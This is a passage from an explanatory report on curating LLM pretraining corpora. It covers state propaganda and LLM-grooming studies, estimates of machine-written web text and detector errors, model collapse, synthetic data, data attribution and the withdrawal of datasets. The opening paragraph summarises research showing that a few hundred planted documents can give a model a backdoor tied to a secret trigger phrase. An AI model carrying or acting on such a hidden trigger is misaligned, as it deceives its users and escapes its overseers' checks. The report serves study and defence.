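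This result does not mean that 250 web pages could teach a model a false drug dose. Thousands of correct pages would contradict a false claim about a common drug, but ordinary pages contain nothing about what should follow a secret phrase, so they don't contradict the planted documents. Fact-checking would not help much against such documents, since they need not make any factual claim.

### Propaganda aimed at AI systems

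The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles, and many researchers believe that its operators want to influence AI systems. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports roughly 40,000 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, compared with 37 a year earlier.

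DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models, but its tests gave mixed results. It tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian influence site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have learned from them without memorising the wording.

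The evidence is stronger for state media that operate openly. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared an open multilingual corpus with media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. It found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%.

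The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B further training on state-coordinated text. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. These documents were concentrated at the end of training, and might have less effect if mixed into a full corpus. The researchers also compared 37 countries and found that commercial models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom, a correlation that fits the experiment but doesn't establish the cause. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the paper, later repeated the memorisation tests and found that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the models in the paper did.

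An accuracy check would miss much of this material, because a newspaper can favour its government by choosing which true stories to print.

#### The dispute over scale

Most of the public argument is about chatbots that search the web while answering, so it bears only indirectly on training corpora. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) criticises that figure because NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, chose obscure ones, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from those that called it disinformation. In the paper's own test, four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 questions, of which 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations were in answers to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. The paper therefore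 attributes the results to "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is scarce, and finds little sign of successful manipulation.

Other studies got very different results, largely because they asked models about different topics. The Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose thinly covered topics for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), and two models repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70% of answers. The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, while 52% rebutted them, according to a July 2026 report by InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site.

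*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of these citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to open state media and institutions. Such sources appeared most often in answers on well-documented topics, so a lack of other sources (a "data void") cannot fully explain the citations. The paper mainly attributes them to how assistants select sources.

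On present evidence, the covert network seems to be a smaller problem than its volume of articles suggests, and ordinary state media a larger one. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites to exclude. Excluding those sites from a corpus would take far less work than checking every claim, and it resembles how a librarian treats a disreputable publisher.

Such a list would need constant updating. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from a sanctioned Russian agency, and InternetUA reported in June 2026 that they include plans for sites that look like Wikipedia and for about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. A hosting company has already shut down at least three of the imitation encyclopedias. Quality classifiers would probably give high scores to pages like these, since rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia tends to raise its score.

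### Why some false text is worth keeping

Scattered errors do less damage than organised ones. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs. If 95 pages give Canberra as the capital of Australia and five give Sydney, a well-trained model will put about 95% of the probability on Canberra, and will always answer Canberra if it picks the most likely word. This protection fails for facts that appear on only one or two pages, and those are also the facts a checker is least likely to know.

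Some bad text may even be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied toxic language, such as insults and slurs. They trained models of about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, up to 25% of the corpus. As the share of 4chan rose, the models produced more toxic text but also became better at recognising it. A moderate amount improved their scores on MMLU.

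The researchers then adjusted each model's internal activity while it wrote, pushing it away from a direction associated with toxicity. After this correction, models trained with some 4chan text were less toxic than the model trained without any, although with the strongest correction the benefit reversed when the share of 4chan text became too high.

Their explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions to store them in, so concepts overlap. They measure the overlap of concept *i* as

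E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over every other concept j

where *v* is the direction for a concept, scaled to length 1. In a very small test model, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and adding more examples reduced the overlap. A concept with a clearer direction of its own is easier to suppress without disturbing the rest.

It is uncertain whether this carries over to falsehood. Toxic posts differ from polite ones in their wording, but a date's wording doesn't show whether it is wrong. A model could learn to recognise a false claim from pages that quote it and explain the mistake, but a crude claim-checker would throw those pages away. A fact-check of the laboratory story has to repeat it, a history of medicine has to describe bloodletting, and a novel describes invented events. Libraries keep all of these and label fiction or shelve it separately. Corpus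 builders could label fiction too, and a checker would need to recognise whether a page asserts a claim, reports it or invents it.

None of these experiments shows that removing ordinary errors from a corpus makes a model more truthful. Alber and colleagues showed that adding medical falsehoods makes models more harmful. Varshney and colleagues found better mathematics and coding after selecting for correctness, but did not measure truthfulness, and the filter in *Edu-QuRating* selects for good teaching as well as accuracy. A fair test would compare two corpora with the same subjects, style and number of tokens that differed only in how many of their claims were true. Building them would require a reliable way to tell which claims are true, at least for a sample large enough to train on.

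## How much machine-written text is in training corpora, and what harm does it do?

Language models now write a noticeable share of the pages that corpus builders collect. Machine-written text is model output that enters a corpus unlabeled, usually from the web. It differs from synthetic data, which developers generate for training and whose origin they therefore know. A librarian can ask a publisher who wrote a book, but few web pages disclose the use of a model, so researchers have to infer it from the wording.

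### The share of web pages

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 archive contained text that a model had written or edited, up from about 2% at the end of 2021. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

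They used two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars. Open Pangram is a language model trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Binoculars, which needs no such examples, compares how surprising a text is to one language model with how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first. Machine-written text tends to be unusually predictable by this measure.

Both detectors make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag differs from the share that is machine-written. If a detector flags a share *F* of all pages, wrongly flags a share *a* of human pages and catches a share *s* of machine-written ones, then

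true share = (F − a) / (s − a)

Visokay and colleagues used a version of this correction in which error rates vary by language, type of site, length of text and links from other sites. They found *a* by running the detectors on crawls from before 2022, when hardly any pages could have been machine-written.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found signs of machine writing on 10% of English pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% of English pages, although both studies used the same archive and the same Open Pangram detector.

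Part of the difference is that Pew reported the flagged share without correcting for the detector's errors. At Pew's setting, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it catches 72% of machine-written pages, as it did on a standard test at the other team's setting, the formula gives a corrected share of (10 − 1)/(72 − 1), or about 13%. The corrected share would reach 33% only if the detector missed more than 70% of machine-written pages.

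The rest of the gap may come from differences in the text each team gave the detector. Pew used Common Crawl's ready-made plain text, which includes page menus. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and left out the 42% of captured pages that had too little of it. For now, the share of English pages with some machine writing is probably between a tenth and a third.

### How often detectors are wrong

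*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reduced errors by judging whole sites. It combined Binoculars scores from 15 pages of each site, so a few wrong scores mattered less. The table compares its error rates on test sites with those of detectors that judge one text at a time.

| Detector and language | Human text wrongly flagged | Machine text missed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram, English | 4.5% of web pages | 28% |
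| Open Pangram, other languages | 1% of test texts | 64% |
| Binoculars, English | 1% of test texts | 27% |
| Binoculars, other languages | 1% of test texts | 85% |
| Pangram 4, a commercial detector | 0.01% of web pages | 29% in languages other than English |
| Binoculars over 15 pages of a site, English | 0.12% of sites | 1.5% of sites |

Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human test texts, but it flagged 4.5% of old English-only web pages and 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language. Its mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

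When He and Govindan looked at the human-written sites their method got wrong, they found a different cause. One of the sites hosts the Bible. Models have trained on so many copies of it that its wording is highly predictable, and a detector that relies on predictability misclassifies it as machine-written. Other famous texts could be misclassified for the same reason. *SynthSentry* (2026) points to legal, clinical and source-code text as human writing with similarly predictable structure.

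People writing in a second language may also use more predictable wording. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers wrote for an English test. The detectors flagged an average of 61% of these essays as machine-written but were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. Those detectors are now old, but the error rates in the table do not separate native from non-native writers, so we cannot tell from them whether the problem has gone away. A corpus builder who deleted every flagged page might remove a lot of English writing from India or Nigeria without noticing.

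### New pages, news, Wikipedia and science

A crawl contains many old pages, so machine-written text makes up a larger share of newly published pages than of the crawl as a whole. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled sites by the date when the Internet Archive first saved them, and ran a Pangram detector on the longest paragraph of each page. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, sampled 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and used three commercial detectors, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

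Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. An independent test had found that Pangram wrongly flags 0.08% of human texts. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) describes a similar check on 2,909 new English articles, using Binoculars and the commercial detector GPTZero.

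Scientific papers allow another method, which needs no verdict on any single text. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied it to more than 15 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. It works as follows:

1. For each word, count the share of abstracts that contain it in each year.
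2. Use the years before ChatGPT to project the share expected in 2024.
3. Subtract the expected share from the actual one. The difference is the word's excess.
4. Repeat the calculation for a group of style words, counting abstracts that contain at least one of them.

If a group of words would normally appear in 4% of abstracts but appears in 9%, scientists probably used models to write or edit at least 5% of abstracts. The true figure could be much higher, because many abstracts that a model edited contain none of these words. It could be somewhat lower if scientists have picked up the words from reading machine-written text. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) uses a newer method, also based on changes in word frequency, to estimate the share among full papers.

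| Text | Period | Estimated share with machine writing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New websites in English | Mid-2025 | 35%, written or assisted | Dolezal and colleagues |
| New articles in English | Early 2025 to March 2026 | About half, mostly machine-written | Graphite, in Axios |
| American newspaper articles | June to September 2025 | 9.1%, wholly or partly | Russell and colleagues |
| New English Wikipedia articles | August 2024 | About 5% | *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* |
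| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% | Kobak and colleagues |
| Open-access biomedical papers | End of 2025 | 89% | *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* |

The 89% covers any paper with excess vocabulary, including those where a researcher used a chatbot to correct the English in a finished draft. Excluding all of these papers would remove nearly all recent open-access biomedicine. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles in newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller newspapers.

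The Wikipedia figure is old, and editors have since restricted machine-written text. The German edition voted in February 2026 to prohibit text that a language model has created or edited, with exceptions for some translation and research tools (The Decoder, *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*). The English edition banned machine-written articles the following month (Çelebi, 2026, *Wikipedia officially bans AI-generated articles*). Such rules may have some effect. Wiki Education reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* that detected AI use among students who write for the encyclopedia fell to just above 10% after it began to intervene in 2025.

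### The share in a filtered corpus

The share of machine-written text in a finished corpus depends on the age of its crawls and on its filters. Extrapolating back from Visokay and colleagues' growth rates gives about 11% of pages with some machine-written text in January 2025. Dolma 3 drew on crawls up to the end of 2024, most of them from before ChatGPT, so its share before filtering was probably lower. The pool behind DCLM's corpus stops before 2023 and, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), probably contains only a small amount. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reported significant amounts of machine-generated text even in C4, an older corpus, for example from translation software.

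He and Govindan come closest to measuring how much filtered text is machine-written, because they counted only pages that pass the quality rules of an earlier version of Dolma. Among archived English sites with at least 15 such pages, the share that was mostly machine-written rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% between January and July 2026. Dolma's rules offered little protection, since they removed only about 15% of the pages with enough English text to test.

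The researchers consider 20.9% a lower bound, because detectors that need little computing power often miss text from the newest models. The figure is also a share of sites, not tokens, so a newspaper with a million human-written articles counts the same as a blog with 15 pages. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for FineWeb-Edu or any other corpus filtered by a quality classifier.

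### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when successive models train on the output of earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues established the term in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original text in every generation, the models got only slightly worse.

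A bell curve shows the mechanism in its simplest form. Draw 100 numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1, where the variance measures how widely the numbers spread around their average. Fit a new bell curve to these numbers, draw 100 new ones from it, discard the old ones and repeat. The 100 numbers always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, so each fitted curve is on average slightly too narrow. After *k* rounds the expected variance is

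(1 − 1/100)^k

The average variance shrinks by 1% a round and falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 rounds. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up.

Rare facts can disappear faster. If one page in a thousand mentions a fact, a random batch of 100 pages has a 90% chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on that batch cannot pass it on.

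#### The replies

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that nobody deletes the old web when new pages appear. In the bell-curve example, suppose that every round adds 100 new numbers and keeps all the earlier ones. Round *j* then fits a curve to 100*j* numbers, and the expected variance after *k* rounds is

(1 − 1/(100 × 1²)) × (1 − 1/(100 × 2²)) × … × (1 − 1/(100 × k²))

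The losses get smaller so quickly that their total stays under 2%, however many rounds follow.

| Rounds | Expected variance if new numbers replace old | Expected variance if all numbers stay | Original numbers in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 61% | 98.4% | 2% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% | 1% |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The model's error keeps growing if synthetic data replace the old data, but stays below a fixed limit if the synthetic data are added to the old. Small language models trained on children's stories showed the same pattern.

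Their result assumes that the training set grows every round. A developer who draws a fixed number of tokens from a growing web gets less of the old text each time, so the outcome would probably fall between the two columns. An age limit that excluded all text from before 2022 would move the process towards replacement, which is another reason to keep old text.

Dohmatob and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). In their theory, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can limit how much a model learns, so that adding more of the same mixture eventually stops helping. This does not contradict the accumulation result, where "collapse" means that errors grow without limit. Here it means that errors stop falling as the corpus grows. For example, if a tenth of all pages repeat the same mistake, collecting ten times as many pages in the same mixture leaves that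 proportion unchanged.

*Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) considers a case closer to the web, in which synthetic examples repeatedly enter the data and nobody can identify them. It seeks a training method that still produces better models every round. The paper notes that careful selection of synthetic data can reduce the risk of collapse or even make the data an advantage.

The web also differs from the experiments in ways that probably slow collapse. It contains output from many models, and Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether the damage carries over from one family of models to another. People also select and edit much of the model output they publish, which adds information the model did not supply. Nobody knows how much selection a typical content farm does.

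### Synthetic data on purpose

While researchers debated collapse, developers began to generate training text in large quantities. Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, reports that the latest models train on trillions of synthetic tokens and about as many tokens of unaltered text. Nvidia used models to rephrase around 2 trillion tokens of web text for Nemotron-CC, and the Chinese company Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of reasoning for its GLM-4.5 models. *BeyondWeb* (2025) presents synthetic data as a way past the "data wall", the point where adding more web text brings diminishing returns. The paper comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has an interest in that conclusion.

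Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) to find out what amount of synthetic data helps. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic data: web pages that a model had rephrased, and textbook-style text that a model had written.

- A mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone, when the training budget was large.
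- Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text.
- Textbook-style text alone led to notably higher error on many kinds of writing.

The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%, though it varied with model size and budget. The researchers saw no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the patterns the theory predicts. This is probably because a rephrased page takes its subject and most of its facts from the original, while a textbook written without a source can draw only on what its generator learned in training. The experiment covered a single generation, so it did not test what happens when the next model rephrases this one's output.

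Gains like these could be misleading if the generated text contained test questions. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a check for runs of ten or more matching words. In the worst case, 5,991 of 10.5 million generated documents (0.057%) shared such a run with a test. The check would miss reworded questions.

Developers also have more control over synthetic data than over machine-written pages. They choose the source and the prompt, and can discard poor results. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists outside knowledge and filtering after generation as two common ways to improve quality. A page from a content farm may have been produced with neither, so the success of synthetic data is weak evidence that machine-written text is harmless.

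### Harm found so far

In 2024, Hugging Face tested whether machine-written text in web crawls harms the models trained on them. It trained two models of 1.8 billion parameters on text from each of the FineWeb dataset's 96 crawls, and counted words and phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". *FineWeb* reports that these became much more common in crawls after early 2023, yet models trained on the latest crawls performed well. The share of machine-written text was still small then, and each model trained on only 27 billion tokens. Hugging Face warned that larger models might react differently.

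More recently, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) recorded how well the company's base models, the models that come out of pretraining, predict unseen text. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) and calculated that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The models therefore improved faster in the months when machine-written text spread fastest.

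This rules out the idea that the spread of machine-written text has already stopped progress in pretraining. It cannot show that the text does no harm, because better methods or more computing power could outweigh the damage, and OpenAI may filter out much of the text or train heavily on sources other than the web. The test text was also OpenAI's own code, and a model could get better at predicting code while losing rare historical facts or minority dialects, the losses to expect first under the theory of collapse.

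Dolezal and colleagues used an embedding model to compare pairs of pages and found that pages AI had written or helped to write were 33% more similar in meaning to one another than other pages were. A corpus with more of these pages probably has less variety for the same number of tokens.

Researchers disagree about whether machine-written text is less accurate. Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41% of the newspaper articles that Pangram labelled as machine-written, 8.2 times the rate in human-written news. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of machine writing on the web in a given month and the rate of false statements. But they had only about 33 monthly samples, and a change in a minority of pages would be hard to see in a monthly average. Russell and colleagues' direct comparison of articles is a stronger test, but it covers only newspapers.

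### Do quality classifiers keep machine-written text out?

A quality classifier could lower the share of machine-written text or raise it. Let *q* be the share before filtering, and let *r* be the rate at which machine-written pages pass the filter divided by the rate for human pages. Then

share after filtering = qr / (qr + 1 − q)

If 24% of pages are machine-written and they pass the filter twice as often as human-written pages, they make up 39% of the filtered corpus. If they pass half as often, they make up 14%.

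Some quality classifiers are trained partly on machine-written examples of good text. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that DCLM's filter is one of them. *GneissWeb* (2025) relies more heavily on such examples. Of the 200,000 good examples for its own filter, 190,000 came from Cosmopedia, a synthetic collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the Mixtral model, and the other 10,000 were web pages selected using Mixtral. Since machine rewriting also raises quality scores, these filters may well favour machine-written pages.

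However, FineWeb-Edu's filter may discard many machine-written pages because they are advertisements. A study by He and Govindan found that mostly machine-written sites sell goods and services more often than other sites do, and the filter reduces the share of pages about business. A team could settle the question by running a good detector on a recent crawl before and after filtering, and comparing pages on the same subjects.

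The source of a page is a better guide to machine writing than its polish. In the August 2026 crawl, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of pages on .com domains had some machine writing, compared with 14.6% on .org and about 6% on .edu and .gov. Links from other sites made a difference too:

| Domains, ranked by links from other important domains | Pages with machine writing |
|---|---|
| Top 0.001%, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive | 11.6% |
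| Bottom 90%, such as small businesses and personal sites | 27.5% |

These differences remained when the researchers compared pages of similar language and length. Link rank is a poor measure of expertise, but it carries some information here. Even so, nearly three quarters of the pages on the least connected domains had no machine writing, so excluding those domains would discard far more human text than machine text.

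### What libraries ask about machine-written books

Libraries have begun to write rules for the same problem. Boise Public Library's *The Nature and Quality of Materials* (2011, revised May 2025) excludes works made "primarily by Artificial Intelligence (AI) without clear human involvement", citing their lack of coherence, factual accuracy and quality. The regulation also generally excludes self-published non-fiction because no editor has overseen it or checked the facts.

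Boise's stated reason may not last, since current models write coherent prose and will probably make fewer factual errors over time. The objection to self-published books is more likely to last, because a book that nobody has checked is a risk however fluent it is, and a model can produce such books faster than any person.

Salt Lake County Library, in Utah, decides case by case. Its librarians described their approach in January 2026 in a webinar for WebJunction, a training service for library staff. According to WebJunction's *Considering AI in your collection policy*, they would consider:

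- an audiobook with an AI narrator, if no version with a human narrator exists
- an AI translation, if it is good and a person has verified it
- an experimental work in which AI is part of the story or the process.

They prefer works that disclose how the author or publisher used AI, and are less likely to buy works with glaring errors. Some of their staff strongly oppose machine-made works, while others see no difference from human ones. Concerns about tone and content delayed the staff training that was meant to help.

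Both libraries ask whether a person took responsibility for the work and whether the work is good. A detector can't determine either. It may flag both a careful translation that a native speaker has corrected and a page that a content farm published unread, and a quality classifier may pass both. Disclosure would help, but it is rare on the web. Russell and colleagues examined 200 newspaper articles that Pangram had flagged and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

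Corpus builders could apply Salt Lake County's rules most easily to their own synthetic data, because they can record which model wrote each document, which page it started from and whether anyone checked a sample. For web pages, given the error rates, builders would do better to judge whole sites than single pages. A builder could reasonably leave out a site that is mostly machine-written and names no author or editor, but would keep the site of a hospital that publishes machine-translated leaflets under its own name and has a nurse check them.

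## What does it mean to remove a work after a model has learned from it?

A corpus builder may discover a bad site only after a model has trained on it. A library removes a book by discarding its only copy, but removing text from a training corpus involves three tasks: leaving it out of the next version, trying to recall copies that other people have downloaded, and trying to undo its effect on finished models. Leaving text out is technically easy, but the builder has to decide which text should go.

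### Weeding by use

Libraries decide which books to weed largely by how much they are used, and this is the best-tested part of weeding. Herman Fussler and Julian Simon studied borrowing for *Patterns in the Use of Books in Large Research Libraries* (1961), partly to identify books that could move to storage. Of the variables they examined, recent use was the best single predictor of future use. Loan records miss books that people read in the building, so Fussler and Simon also put questionnaires in selected books for six months. According to *A Statistical Analysis of Patrons’ In-Library Information Consumption Behaviors of Print Materials*, they concluded that low borrowing also helps predict low use inside the library.

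Stanley Slote, who spent much of his career studying weeding, found that the time since a book was last used best predicts whether anyone will use it again, as Greiner (2012) reports in *Weeding, Part 2*. A University of Pittsburgh study published in 1979 tracked the books its library had acquired in 1969. About 40% of them were not borrowed in the first six years, and the researchers estimated that each of those had about a one in fifty chance of ever being borrowed. *A Simple Stochastic Model for Library Loans* fitted a two-parameter model to the published data and reached different conclusions, so the forecasts are probably less reliable than the loan counts.

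The CREW manual combines a limit on time without use with age limits and a list of faults. Greiner (2012) complained in *Weeding, Part 1*, a post on an American Library Association blog, that no study known to the writer had shown that this method produces a better collection. Greiner also disliked discarding worn books that people still borrowed, and objected that the manual relies on someone else's idea of what a collection should be. The older research supports only the limit on time without use, and that limit predicts borrowing, which differs from a book's value to its borrowers.

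A corpus has no loan record. The model trains on every document, usually once or a fixed number of times, so a count of uses would only reflect the builder's choices. A more useful record would show how much each document affected the model.

### Data attribution as a substitute for loan records

Data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to something a model does, such as answering a question correctly. The direct method is to train the model again without the document and compare the results. This takes one training run per document, so researchers use estimates instead. The best-known estimates use influence functions. For a document *z* and a question *q* with its answer, the influence is

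influence(z, q) = g(q) · H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient for the document z, a list of numbers showing how the model's error on z would change if each parameter moved slightly, and g(q) is the gradient for the question q. When the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that reduces the error on the document also tends to reduce it on the question. H, the Hessian, describes how the error curves around the trained parameters. Including it corrects for some parameters being easier to move than others. For a model with billions of parameters, H is far too large to compute, so practical methods approximate it.

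#### What it costs

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that averaged about three times the speed of the fastest alternative tested. For a model with 32 billion parameters, it scored about 17 passages per second, each 512 tokens long, on four graphics processors. At that rate, scoring the 5.5 trillion tokens behind the larger Olmo 3 model against a single question would take roughly a month on 1,024 processors, compared with about 47 days for training the model.

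Storing the gradients would avoid most of the computation for later questions. But *LoRIF* (2026) points out that storing them at this scale is expensive and that compressing them makes the estimates worse. It describes gradient-based attribution as still impractical for the largest models. Its demonstration used a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, whereas Dolma 3 had billions of documents.

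#### How accurate it is

Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than computing time. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different methods predict the effects of changing the training data. It measured the correlation between predicted and actual effects across 256 subsets of the data and 500 test texts, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. For a model with 1.38 billion parameters, the paper's own method did best, at 0.17, and took 9.9 hours on one processor. LoGRA, an established method based on gradients, reached 0.11 and would take an estimated 52 hours. A general-purpose model for comparing texts reached 0.13 without using any information from the trained model.

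Easier tests give much higher figures. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.845 for GPT-2 after further training it on only 512 short passages and removing one passage at a time. Document scores also depend on the method used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on fine-tuned models and found little agreement between those that use different kinds of information, such as gradients and shared vocabulary. A builder who dropped the lowest-scoring documents would therefore drop different ones depending on the method.

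Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked what the top-scoring texts contain. They trained small models on Wikipedia and on a collection of openly licensed text. They then removed the sentences that supported particular facts, such as those mentioning both Warsaw and Poland, and trained the models again to find which facts they could no longer answer. For these facts, at most 35% of the ten texts ranked most influential mentioned both halves of the fact. When the researchers looked more closely at the Wikipedia model, they found that about two thirds of the top texts mentioned only one half, and some were just fragments, such as a place name and a date. They warn that developers who rely on such scores could remove the wrong data.

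*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's attempt to remove harmful training data. The team scored documents by how much they contributed to toxic output from a small model. Dropping the worst 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. When the team instead scored single words and their neighbours and suppressed their effect during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Much of the harm came from short passages inside documents that were otherwise worth keeping.

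A book that people borrowed last year will probably be borrowed again next year, but even a perfect score may not predict how useful a document will be later. Matlin and colleagues argue that a document that helped a model may add little once the model has learned from it, while one that made no difference early in training may become useful later. The score also depends on which questions the builder asks. A page about a small village would have almost no influence on the results of a general test, so a builder who weeded by that test would discard it.

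For now, attribution is more useful for suggesting which kinds of text to test than for deciding what to delete, and the tests take a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how small models learn grammar, used 190 processor-hours to estimate influence and about 5,700 hours on faster processors to train 275 models, nearly all of them to check the estimates.

### Copies that outlive a withdrawal

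After a builder removes a text from a corpus, older copies of the corpus remain on other people's computers. BookCorpus is an early example. Researchers compiled it in 2015 from about 11,000 free books on Smashwords, a self-publishing site, and Google and OpenAI used it to train BERT and the first GPT model. The researchers later stopped distributing it, but other people rebuilt it from the same site and shared their versions. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent found only 7,185 different books among the 11,000, many with notices that restricted copying.

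One of the remakes became part of the Pile, a corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020. The Pile also included Books3, a collection of about 197,000 books from a pirate site, which Meta later used to train its first Llama models. In 2023 the host of Books3 took it down after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. File-sharing networks still carried copies, and the takedown did not change the models already trained on the books.

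Alexandra Luccioni, Frances Corry and colleagues proposed a formal procedure for withdrawing datasets in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022), after finding several withdrawn datasets still in circulation. A dataset's makers would publish their reasons, assess the risks, reduce the disruption for users, set a timetable, allow appeals and state what should happen to the dataset afterwards. Conferences and journals would check whether new papers used withdrawn data, and a central repository would record every withdrawal and change.

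Museums and libraries have a comparable procedure called deaccessioning, the formal, recorded removal of an item from a collection. In a museum, a curator typically writes down the reasons, staff check that the museum owns the object, the director or governing board approves the decision, and the museum keeps its records afterward. A museum can carry out its decision because it has the object, but a dataset's makers can only ask other people to delete their copies. They could make this easier by publishing a list of the removed documents, so that anyone with an old copy could remove the same ones without downloading the whole corpus again.

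A public record of removals also matters for research. If someone quietly deletes Books3 from the Pile and keeps the name, two teams can report results on "the Pile" after training on different corpora.

### Undoing the effect on a trained model

Pretraining again without a document removes that document's effect, but the new model may still learn the same information from other text. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the original model got about 660 facts right that had reasonable support in the corpus. After the researchers filtered out the supporting sentences and trained a new model, it got 261 of those facts wrong and about 400 right. The filter probably missed some sentences, and the model could infer other facts from related ones.

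Whether retraining a model without a work is enough depends on the reason for removal. An author who withdraws a book wants the developer to stop using that copy, and retraining without it achieves this. Someone who wants a false medical claim removed needs the model to stop making the claim, whichever page it came from.

#### Retraining on partitioned data

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a form of retraining that takes less computation in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part, and combines the models' answers. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, starting from a checkpoint saved before training reached the document.

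The saving shrinks quickly as removals accumulate. If there are *S* equal parts and *k* documents to remove, scattered at random, the expected share of the parts that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

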